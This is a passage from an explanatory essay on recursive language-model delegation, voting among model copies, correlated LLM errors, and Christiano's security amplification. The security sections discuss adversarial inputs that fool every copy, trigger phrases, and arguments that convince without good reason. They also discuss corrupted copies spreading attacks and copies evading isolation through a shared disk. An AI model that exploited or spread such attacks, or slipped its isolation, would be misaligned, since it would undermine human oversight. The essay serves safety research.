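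A copy gets the puzzle, the values chosen so far, and the conditions that remain. If the answer is already clear, it replies yes or no. Otherwise, it asks another copy to suppose that one more variable is true. If the reply is no, the first copy asks again with that variable false. These queries form the same tree as for a formula with alternating variables, except that every variable is a "for some" variable, so one yes is enough at each step.

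Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on records of a standard search program solving puzzles in this way. They tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three difficulty levels and compared it with published results for much larger models that had received only instructions:

| Model | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
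| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |

The model saw no hard puzzles in training, so its 64 per cent suggests that it learned something of the search procedure and didn't just memorise answers. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the model does better than guessing but is far from reliable. The small model also had special training that the large ones didn't, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from recursion. Measuring that would require training the same small model to write the same search in a single context.

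Yang and colleagues' second experiment has that control. They trained tiny models, with 3.18 million parameters, to identify which player can force a win from a position in Go on a 4×4 board. All the models learned from the same records of an exact solver, presented in different forms. One model wrote out the whole search in a single context, the usual chain-of-thought method. Another summarised its work within a single context, a method called PENCIL. The recursive model evaluated each position in a separate context, which returned only "win" or "lose".

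| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the full search, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Reproduces the full search, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right final answer, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right final answer and a valid proof, familiar lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

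Chain of thought and recursion differed by only about two points when judged on final answers alone. Yang and colleagues didn't trust this measure, because there are only two possible answers and a model can reach the right one through a faulty search. When they also required the search to hold up as a proof, the difference grew to fifteen points.

Recursion shrank the contexts by a factor of 303 compared with chain of thought, as the theory suggests. On longer searches, it did far better than either alternative but still failed to reproduce more than 60 per cent of the searches. A longer search gives the copies more chances to make a mistake, which voting at every step is meant to deal with.

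### Problems longer than those in training

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether short contexts, besides saving space, help a model learn the right procedure. Three of its four authors had worked on the previous paper, so it is a follow-up, not an independent check.

Their models evaluate nested expressions and keep only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. Again, one model sees the whole written calculation, while the other sees only the sub-problem it is working on. Both use the same network design and learn from the same calculations.

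On new problems like those in training, recursion has little advantage. It reaches high accuracy with fewer examples, but chain of thought catches up when there are enough. The paper gives a theoretical reason. A model that sees everything can work out which text belongs to the current sub-problem and ignore the rest, and it needs only a slightly larger network to do so. If ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down the correct rule for a sub-problem and m is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the recursive model's error rate is at most

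(ℓ ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / m

For chain of thought, the bound replaces ℓ with Cℓ + C₀, where C and C₀ are constants that don't depend on the task. If the rule takes 10,000 bits, there are a million examples, and δ is 5 per cent, the recursive model's error is at most about 0.7 per cent. If C were 2 and C₀ were negligible, the limit for chain of thought would be about 1.4 per cent. Both limits approach zero as the number of examples grows. The bound assumes that the learner finds the shortest rule that fits its training data, which real training only approximates.

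The methods separate when the problems become longer. Yang and colleagues trained both models on calculations of up to 595 tokens and then tested them on longer ones:

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit up to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
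| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On problems twice as long as those in training, chain of thought is about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random. The recursive model keeps most of its accuracy because a long calculation consists largely of sub-problems like those in its training. It loses accuracy on the longest problems, where some sub-problems are longer than any in training.

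Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because the model that sees everything learns shortcuts. To test this, they built six sets of training problems in which some irrelevant feature of the full calculation always predicted the answer. In one set, a value returned deep inside the calculation equaled the final result, so the model could copy it instead of calculating. In another, the answer depended on whether it appeared at an even or odd position in the text. They then tested on problems where the feature no longer predicted the answer.

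Chain of thought scored at least 99.7 per cent on problems with the link intact. Without the link, its accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent, and in 70 to 99 per cent of cases the model gave the answer the shortcut predicted. The recursive model scored between 86.0 and 99.7 per cent without the link. With the link intact, as in training, it did worse than chain of thought on one of the six sets, scoring 90.3 per cent against 99.7.

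The paper also proves that a strong enough preference for simple rules makes this failure unavoidable. Suppose the model that sees everything finds a rule shorter than any correct rule based on the sub-problem alone. If it still answered every training sub-problem correctly without the surrounding text, its rule would be a correct rule for the sub-problem alone, yet shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible. So it must get at least one training sub-problem wrong when that sub-problem appears alone.

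The six tests favour recursion by design, because Yang and colleagues put every shortcut in text that the recursive model couldn't see. Hiding the rest of the calculation would not protect against a misleading feature inside the sub-problem, because both models would see it. If the recursive model answers a sub-problem correctly in training, it is guaranteed to answer it correctly inside any larger problem, but it has no such guarantee for a sub-problem it has never seen.

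## Can a group be more reliable or harder to attack than its members?

One wrong answer in a tree of copies can make the final answer wrong. If the top copy puts questions to ten copies, and each of those puts questions to ten more, the tree has 111 copies. Suppose each copy makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that no copy makes a mistake is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 per cent.

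Voting can correct most of these errors. Suppose three copies do each job and the system keeps any answer that at least two of them give. The vote can go wrong only if at least two copies err. If each copy has an error rate of ε, the probability of this is 3ε² − 2ε³. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, and the chance that all 111 votes go right is about 97 per cent.

The system has to vote on each job inside the tree. If it ran the whole tree three times and voted only on the final answers, at least two of the three runs would be free of mistakes about 25 per cent of the time, which is less often than a single run would be. Voting on every job takes 333 calls if the three copies on a job share one set of answers from the level below, and 2,793 if each copy asks its own ten questions.

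Whatever counts the votes can also fail. John von Neumann considered this problem for circuits made of unreliable parts, in which a majority gate combines three copies of each computation. As Schulman (2003) explains, if the gate fails one time in six or more, its output is always less reliable than its inputs. A more reliable gate can help, but the output is never more reliable than the gate. If the copies and the gate each fail 1 per cent of the time, the output is wrong about 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Ordinary software can count identical answers almost perfectly, but when answers are worded differently, a copy has to judge whether they agree, and it can make mistakes too.

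### Copies that judge each other's proposals

Most of the tasks Christiano had in mind have many acceptable answers, so three good copies may give three different ones. The procedure he proposed in 2016 for reliability amplification therefore uses approval votes instead of counting matching answers. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. His program *alba* applies this procedure to the agent before it builds HCH.

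How well this works depends on what happens when exactly one of the three copies is bad, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the two good copies can't tell the bad proposal from the others, the system will pick it a third of the time, and the failure rate will still be about ε. If they let it through only a tenth of the time, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.32 per cent, and the tree of 111 copies has a 70 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

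Christiano also described a case in which no procedure helps. Suppose there are a hundred possible answers, one of them bad, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise other good answers, the failure rate can't fall below 1 per cent.

Tasks with several steps are harder, because a vote on each action may select the first step of a plan that only one copy understands. If that copy fails later, the others can't carry on. The copies therefore need shared notes complete enough for any of them to continue. They also need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could propose something harmful in a way they can't detect, or use its vote to favour whichever good proposal is more likely to go wrong.

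Finally, copies that spend time judging proposals have less time to think about the question, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. Capability amplification has the opposite effect, because a bigger tree has more places for errors. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ and divides the error rate by R. It takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds to undo the extra errors, so the system comes out ahead if

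Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If R′ is 10 and R is 3, each capability round must gain more than 2.1 times what a reliability round loses. Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain.

The condition is easier to meet if voting turns ε into about 3ε², as in a simple majority. If R′ is 10, one round of each kind turns ε into about 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε starts below one in 300, so the agent has to be quite reliable before the cycle starts. An error rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent, but one of 1 per cent rises to nearly 3 per cent.

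### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out all the moves themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and failed almost every time with more.

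Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. Each copy receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. The copies form a chain, like the one in Hubinger's proof that weak HCH can solve PSPACE problems.

For each move, the system keeps asking copies until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

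1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99 per cent, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million. That gives only a 34 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, but a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation needed for a task with s steps grows in proportion to s ln s.

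The steps have to be small. If each copy made 500 moves at a time instead of one, with 99 per cent accuracy per move, fewer than one copy in a hundred would get all 500 right, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the whole task would take over a hundred times as much computation. For the same reason, the tree of 111 copies should vote on every job.

The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with an error rate of around one in a thousand, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system made every move correctly, whereas without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

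The errors weren't entirely independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and throwing away answers that were very long or badly formatted removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for this move, both copies read the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disc for the top one. They chose the same illegal move but recorded the new position differently, so the system counted their votes separately. If they had recorded it the same way, both votes would have counted toward the same wrong answer.

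The experiment shows that copies can reliably carry out a known plan, but it doesn't show that they can find one. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately put the strategy in every prompt, and a short ordinary program could follow it too. In a smaller experiment, the copies also voted on how to split a problem and how to combine the results. With enough votes, they multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers correctly 95 per cent of the time. Multiplication also has a single right answer, so the smaller experiment doesn't test voting on open questions.

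### When copies make the same mistakes

One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that three identical agents can't usefully check each other. Whether voting helps depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Suppose copies are wrong 1 per cent of the time on average:

- If every question carries a 1 per cent risk, a vote of three reduces the error rate to 0.03 per cent.
- If all copies fail on the same 1 per cent of questions, the error rate stays at 1 per cent however many copies vote.

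Voting can make a group less reliable than a single copy. If each copy fails 90 per cent of the time on 1 per cent of questions and never on the rest, a single copy is wrong 0.90 per cent of the time and a majority of three is wrong 0.97 per cent of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then n voters are worth about

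n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more makes practically no difference.

Different companies' models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing the voters with better models may make their votes less independent.

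In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

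Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, and deliberately included many items on which they were divided. But item difficulty, measured by this disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap.

Recursive delegation uses copies of one model, which have even more in common. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studies models that vote on behalf of individual people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of people, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. For the groups that the models represented worst, five runs were no better than one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tests models on legal documents. Voting over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by less than half a percentage point.

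*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports the opposite for mathematics. It describes a negative correlation between errors across repeated attempts at olympiad problems and concludes that wrong answers scatter rather than cluster. The calculation doesn't support this, because it estimates the correlation separately for each problem, using the average from the same few attempts. The formula then always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the answers were. The calculation also excludes problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, where shared errors would show up most clearly.

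In the competition, voting among eight attempts per problem solved an average of 39.3 of the 50 problems. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was right on about 45 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote, although the extra attempts must explain some of it. Telling the model to use different strategies across the eight attempts didn't reliably help. A system that could recognise a right answer would do better than one that only counts answers, and Christiano's approval vote relies on that ability.

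If errors tend to occur together, a simple majority may also be the wrong rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to choose how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. A system could, for example, require every copy to approve a dangerous action. This would stop more bad actions than a majority rule, but it would not stop a bad action that every copy approves.

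### An input that fools every copy

Suppose one question in a hundred million makes every copy fail. This hardly affects reliability when questions arrive at random, but it is a serious weakness if an attacker is looking for such a question, and adding copies doesn't make one any harder to find.

Christiano gives the example of an argument clever enough to persuade him to sabotage the group. If ten copies of him saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

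Whether voting stops an attack depends on how often the attack works on a single copy. If it works 10 per cent of the time, and the copies respond independently, it will succeed against a majority of eleven only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If it works 60 per cent of the time, it will succeed against a majority about 75 per cent of the time. So voting could stop an attack that some other measure had already made unreliable. Christiano hoped that splitting the input would make attacks unreliable, partly because copies can make random choices that an attacker can't predict.

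Another reader asked Christiano where the random failures that voting corrects would come from, if not from particular inputs. Under Christiano's definition, a copy is either good on every input or, with a small probability, bad. Real errors don't fit neatly into these two categories. Nobody designed move 10,241 as an attack, but an attacker could look for similar positions to confuse that model.

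### What it means to be harder to attack

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly, meaning roughly that it fails to do anything close to what people want. A secure agent may still have bad inputs, as long as finding one takes so much work that nobody will succeed in practice.

The difficulty of attacking a system has more than one measure, because attackers can search in different ways. Capability amplification must be able to improve every kind of ability, but Christiano asked only that security amplification considerably raise some measure of difficulty.

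Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs 10⁸ tries against the original agent. If every round added another 10⁸ tries, the attacker would need 1.1 × 10⁹ after ten rounds, which eleven computers could finish in the time one computer took before. If every round multiplied the number by ten, the attacker would need 10¹⁸. Developers can't make up for small gains by running more rounds indefinitely, because each round includes training a new model.

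The original agent also needs to be fairly secure. If random inputs often make it fail, combining copies won't make the group secure, just as voting can't help copies that are usually wrong. Christiano thought a careful person would be secure enough. Even then, the method can remove only the weaknesses that a model inherits from that person. Training introduces other weaknesses, which need a separate solution.

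### Why splitting might help

Christiano's argument assumes that some queries are more complex than others, and that a group can answer a complex query by splitting it into simpler ones. Splitting must eventually stop. He calls the queries left at that point "foundational", and their complexity is at most k⁰. He writes kᴬ for the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy.

The hope is that k⁰ is below kᴬ, so that every foundational query is too simple to contain an attack. A query at or above kᴬ might be dangerous for any copy that read it whole, but the group would split it until every piece was below kᴬ. An attack on the group would therefore have to be more complex than the simplest attack on a single copy.

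For example, suppose kᴬ is 40 bits and splitting always makes a query at least 5 bits simpler. Each extra bit means a query is half as likely to come up by chance. A group that splits once is safe against all queries below 45 bits, because every piece is below 40. A group whose members are themselves such groups is safe below 50. Each round makes the simplest remaining attack at least 32 (2⁵) times rarer, and ten rounds make it about 10¹⁵ times rarer, which is the kind of multiplication Christiano wanted.

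To make the argument work, he needed five things:

- a procedure for splitting queries
- a measure of complexity
- a reason to believe that every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to believe that every query up to k⁰ is safe
- a reason to believe that a group behaves well whenever all its members do.

His candidate for the procedure was meta-execution, in which no copy has to read the whole query. He later wrote that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. He also left open whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group, and the YouTube example showed how that can fail. The other three items depend on what complexity means.

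### A measure of complexity

Christiano imagines being asked to pick a query at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or divide up all possible questions and flip a coin at each fork. Half of the time, he instead runs this whole process to pick a query, imagines answering it, and chooses one of the resulting sub-queries at random. The process is recursive, but it eventually ends because each time there is an even chance that he uses one of the other strategies.

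Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and a query of complexity k takes about 2ᵏ draws to produce. Complexity differs from length. By Saunders's estimates of how much text fits into a limited set of messages, ten words of ordinary English are about as complex as five random letters.

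An attacker can usually succeed with any of several queries. Suppose 1,024 different wordings of an attack would all work, and each has a complexity of 40 bits. Finding one of them takes about 2³⁰ random draws, while finding a particular one takes about 2⁴⁰. To account for this, Christiano also defines the complexity of a probability distribution η over queries, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q. If the attacker picks one of the 1,024 wordings at random, the complexity is 30 bits.

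### When a sub-query is simpler than its parent

Suppose a copy receives the query Q and sends a sub-query Q′. The argument works only if k(Q′) is smaller than k(Q), which depends on how many other queries could have led to Q′. Christiano's example is the sub-query "When did this event happen?", which could come from someone asking whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression or from someone asking whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

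Call the queries that lead to Q′ its parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each parent produces N sub-queries. The random process can reach Q′ through the parent Qᵢ in three steps:

1. With probability 1/2, it decides to pick a random query and then one of its sub-queries.
2. With probability µ(Qᵢ), the random query is Qᵢ.
3. With probability 1/N, it chooses Q′ from the N sub-queries.

The probability of this route is µ(Qᵢ)/2N. Adding up the routes through all the parents gives a lower bound on µ(Q′). The true value is higher, because the process can also produce Q′ in other ways, such as by typing random characters. So

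µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Suppose N is 16 and Q′ has 1,024 equally likely parents, one of which is Q. The sum is 1,024 times µ(Q), and 2N is 32, so µ(Q′) is more than 32 times µ(Q). The sub-query is therefore at least 5 bits simpler than Q. With only 8 parents, we know only that µ(Q′) is more than a quarter of µ(Q), so the sub-query could be up to 2 bits more complex than Q.

The table shows how much the bound allows complexity to change for different numbers of equally likely parents:

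| Equally likely parents | 16 sub-queries per parent | 1,000 sub-queries per parent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | rises by up to 2 bits | rises by up to 8 bits |
| 32 | falls | rises by up to 6 bits |
| 1,024 | falls by at least 5 bits | rises by up to 1 bit |
| 1,048,576 | falls by at least 15 bits | falls by at least 9 bits |

Splitting a query into more pieces weakens the guarantee, because the random process is then less likely to choose any particular piece. When a query Q is split into N sub-queries, the bound guarantees that a sub-query is simpler than Q if Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of that sub-query's parents. For this to hold, someone who sees only the sub-query must not be able to guess Q with much confidence. With 16 sub-queries, each one has to leave out about 5 bits of information about Q.

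Pointers can help here. The question "Is #1 smaller than #2?" could come from an enormous number of larger tasks, because it doesn't reveal what #1 and #2 are. But if a copy passes on a strange sentence word for word, the sub-query may have very few parents, all of them strange. The bound then gives no protection, and an attacker might supply exactly this kind of text.

Nobody has shown that a useful way of splitting questions gives every sub-query enough parents. Christiano suspected that a proof would need the network linking questions to their sub-questions to be a small-set expander, meaning that most of the links from any small set of queries lead outside the set. That would rule out a small cluster of dangerous queries that come up only in answering one another. He was also sure his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, and expected someone could find a better one.

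One reason for doubt is that complexity measures how rarely a query comes up by chance, while security depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find. For example, a lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10¹⁰ combinations, or about 33 bits, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can open it in at most 100 tries. An attacker who can tell when an input is getting closer to working has a similar advantage. Unless splitting also removes such clues, a query of 60 or 100 bits may be easy to find.

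### Testing the simplest queries

The remaining assumption is that queries up to k⁰ are safe. Christiano proposed testing it by brute force on a careful person who has learned about every known kind of attack. He estimated that a worker who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten workers would produce two million. He guessed that workers deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random choice, which would make a year's work worth between 20 million and two billion random queries. To match 10⁸ random queries, they would need to find attacks 50 times as often.

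He would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful person, and if it had, he expected that training could make the person more resistant. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) and considered 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) unsafe, but he didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. A search that reaches 27 bits can't narrow this down much, and at two million queries a year, 10³⁰ queries would take 5 × 10²³ years.

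Even at 27 bits, finding no attack would leave some doubt. An attack with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 10⁸ random draws. The testers would need about three times as many draws for 95 per cent confidence. They would also have to guess how much their deliberate search helps, and they couldn't check that guess because there is no practical way to draw queries from µ.

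Testing is easier if the bounded agent is a language model, because software can write and run the queries. If each call cost a hundredth of a cent, 10⁸ calls would cost $10,000. Something would still have to recognise bad behaviour in the replies, and every new version of the model would need another test.

Suppose the test shows that queries up to about 27 bits are safe. For the argument to hold, the group must then split every longer query until each copy sees at most 27 bits, or roughly ten words of ordinary English. If some questions can't be split that finely, as the debate over universality suggests, k⁰ will be above 27 bits and the group will have to rely on foundational queries that nobody has tested.

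## Which attacks could survive the splitting?

Christiano's complexity argument concerns how rare attacks are, whatever form they take. When he first proposed meta-execution as a security measure, in October 2016, he instead examined specific attacks, looking for an obstruction, a type of weakness that stays about as easy to exploit after a round of splitting. He considered three candidates: a phrase that makes the agent fail on sight, an argument that convinces without good reason, and an appeal to an intuition that can't be split. He admitted he couldn't show convincingly that meta-execution handles any of them, and tried only to make it plausible.

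His hope rests on the attacker only partly determining the text that a copy reads. The attacker writes the input, but other copies process it and try not to create messages that would trip up a later copy, so the attacker has to overcome their efforts as well. A few copies still have to read raw fragments of the input, and only the small size of the fragments protects them.

### A phrase that makes the agent fail

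Suppose an agent fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". A much stronger group of copies might eventually discover this and filter out the phrase, but Christiano didn't count that as a solution, because the weak agent needs protection long before then and the attacker may be smarter than the defenders. The method therefore has to work without any copy knowing which phrase is dangerous.

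If the input is "The man is not playing solitaire", the first copy sees only "the string with list of characters #1". Other copies group the characters into words, and each word gets a copy that has seen it and can answer questions about it. Further copies work out the grammar with the help of those answers and store the meaning in separate messages:

- #m: "the assertion that #x has property #y"
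- #y: "does not have property #z"
- #z: "is currently doing #w"

Here #x leads to the man and #w to the card game. The tree now has a representation of the sentence, although no copy has read the three dangerous words together.

The copies still have to use the sentence. If the user wants to know whether the man is free to help, some copy may have to consider what he isn't doing, and might reconstruct the phrase in doing so. Christiano made the case harder by supposing that thinking of the phrase is enough to cause the failure. An agent that reads the letters one by one could get as far as "not playing so", guess how the phrase ends, and fail before reading the rest.

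His answer was that copies can behave randomly, so that an attacker can't control exactly which sentences they produce. If a copy picks each of three words at random from ten equally natural alternatives, it produces the dangerous phrase one time in a thousand. In a tree with a million such jobs, the phrase would appear about a thousand times, but voting works well here because each voter chooses its own wording. With three voters per job, about three of the million votes would fail. With five, the chance of even one failed vote would be about 1 per cent.

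The attacker now has to make the copies likely to produce the phrase themselves. That is probably harder than typing it, but nobody has measured how much harder. If an input left only two natural choices for each word, each copy's chance of producing the phrase would rise to one in eight, and a majority vote of three copies would fail about 4 per cent of the time.

The argument doesn't cover common phrases. If the words "one more" make an agent fail, Christiano thought it fair to give up, because such an agent isn't secure enough to start with. A single rare word is also a problem, because splitting a sentence into words still gives one copy the whole word. To avoid this, the copies would have to identify the word from its letters without any of them recognising it. Choosing their own words at random doesn't protect a copy that reads the attacker's word directly.

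All this seems like a lot of work for a thousand-word message, so Christiano planned to spread it over several rounds of amplification. One round splits the message into sentences and gives each sentence to an agent. Another round makes that agent more secure by splitting its sentence into words, since the copies can take more care over smaller tasks.

### An argument that convinces without good reason

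Some attacks don't depend on particular words. Suppose an agent's beliefs usually become more accurate when it reads an argument by a human. Its owners now want it to judge arguments by something much more intelligent, which might be able to convince it of almost anything. Handling individual words carefully doesn't help, because at some point the agent has to decide whether the argument is any good.

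The copies therefore have to split up the evaluation itself. They would ask whether conclusion #x follows from premises #a and #b, and try to answer without opening all three and relying on intuition. Suppose an argument for an investment plan consists of enthusiastic letters from everyone who followed the plan and is still in business. Someone who reads the letters may be persuaded, but a copy that sees only "everyone who did #p and survived recommends #p" may notice that the evidence leaves out the people the plan ruined.

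Christiano believed people can find procedures of this kind that are at least slightly abstract and more accurate than direct intuition, though he considered this largely an empirical question. He thought meta-execution was much more likely to fail to evaluate arguments at all, so that the copies would have to read them directly, than to evaluate them and still be fooled.

To define being fooled, he had to distinguish bad evaluations from good ones. He counts an evaluation as bad if, once he fully understood how it had worked, he would no longer think he should have been persuaded. Being persuaded is not itself a problem. If someone reliable told him that he would hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and end up believing its conclusion, he would accept the conclusion immediately.

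Suppose he looks at an abstract record of how the copies evaluated the argument and still finds it convincing, but he is being fooled. This could happen in two ways. A copy may have been misled into approving a bad step, which another round of splitting could deal with by breaking that step into smaller ones, just as it breaks sentences into words. Or every step may look right, but the record as a whole misleads him about whether the steps add up to a good argument.

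The misleading record could lead to a fixed point, where an attacker constructs an argument that convinces the agent, the evaluation of that argument also looks convincing when the agent examines an abstract record of it, and so on at every further level. Christiano was looking for exactly this kind of obstruction. If an attacker could find such an argument in a billion tries, attacking the system would never take more than a billion tries, no matter how many rounds of amplification were used.

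Christiano thought it conceivable that a plainly wrong argument could have this property, but found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also doubted that such an argument should count as unreasonable, because surviving so much scrutiny suggests that it convinces the agent for reasons the agent endorses.

A common mistake in statistics is close to an example. A test for a disease gives the right result 99 per cent of the time, and a patient tests positive. Someone who has never learned about base rates concludes that the patient is 99 per cent likely to have the disease. If one person in a thousand has it, the true figure is about 9 per cent, because a thousand people will produce about one true positive and ten false ones. This person won't find the mistake by reading a description of their reasoning, or a description of how they checked it, because they don't know about base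 rates at any level of checking.

Christiano could reply that a careful person knows about base rates, or would recognise the mistake once it was explained, but the copies in the tree have only what the starting agent knows and can look up. His test works if "fully understanding" an evaluation includes learning whatever would change the agent's mind. If it means only that the agent reviews its own reasoning, then reviews that review, and so on, the agent can approve reasoning that contains mistakes it can't see.

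### An intuition that nobody can take apart

People often answer a question by going with what seems right and can't say why, so splitting must stop somewhere. Christiano imagined questions that a person can consider in twenty seconds and answer by intuition but can't explain any further. Most of these answers may be right, while a few are very unreliable. For instance, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset someone so much that they answer irrationally. An attacker could then set up a problem so that the decision depends on the unreliable answers.

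Christiano suggested four checks on the surrounding argument:

- Ask the question in many random variants, so that no particular wording or detail decides the answer.
- Examine the question and its meaning abstractly for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here.
- Treat the agent's reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment makes the agent feel that an action is extraordinarily important, that counts in favour of the action but doesn't settle the matter.
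- Collect reactions to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the whole pattern.

The random variants would expose an intuition that depends on wording. If a person answers yes to one version of a question and no to nineteen others that differ only in irrelevant details, the yes is suspect. But if the intuition is wrong, all twenty versions may produce the same wrong answer, for the same reason that eleven copies can all fall for one argument. The abstract examination could still catch the error if some copy knows why such intuitions fail. Treating a reaction as limited evidence is the most robust check, because it reduces the damage even if no one recognises the error. It also makes the system slower to act on correct intuitions.

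If an intuition passes all four checks, Christiano was again unsure on what grounds anyone could call it a vulnerability. As with the fixed point, the argument can go no further because the only available standard is what the agent would think after more checking.

The checks also need copies that can read enough text to follow a thought experiment. Setting one up may take a paragraph, while a low-bandwidth copy might see only seven freely chosen words. That limit prevents the useful reaction as well as the dangerous one.

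### How well-meaning copies can go wrong together

Each attack so far depends on making some copy behave badly. Christiano also described two ways a group could go wrong even if every member were honest and helpful.

Even when the work is split, copies still pass on methods, arguments and warnings, and some of these can spread through the group because they are more likely to be repeated. For example, an answer might end by advising its reader to include the same advice in every later message. If each copy that reads the advice repeats it to 1.2 others on average, one instance becomes about 38 after twenty steps. At an average of 0.8, it would almost certainly have died out by then. Whether the advice is useful doesn't directly affect either figure. Christiano worried that more complicated patterns could grow in this way until they were in effect powerful agents with goals of their own.

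In a tree, replies go only to the copy that asked, which slows the spread of an attack. But that copy can repeat what it learned in its next question to another copy. Pointers protect the copies that pass a message along without opening it, but they also let a dangerous message pass through many copies before one reads it.

An attack can use the same channels. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders noted that the first corrupted copy can try to corrupt others, whether it failed by chance or because of something in the input. Larger trees have more copies that could be the first to fail. Christiano illustrated random failure with a version of himself who, one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. Cousin_it's tree, with 1.1 billion days of work, would contain about 1,100 such days. Voting can deal with these failures if they are scattered,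 but not if each bad copy corrupts its neighbours. Limiting the size of messages helps because the attack has to fit into what one copy may send to another.

An attack could also spread if the copies are less isolated than their designers assumed. For example, copies that are supposed to work separately could pass it on through messages left on a disk they can all write to.

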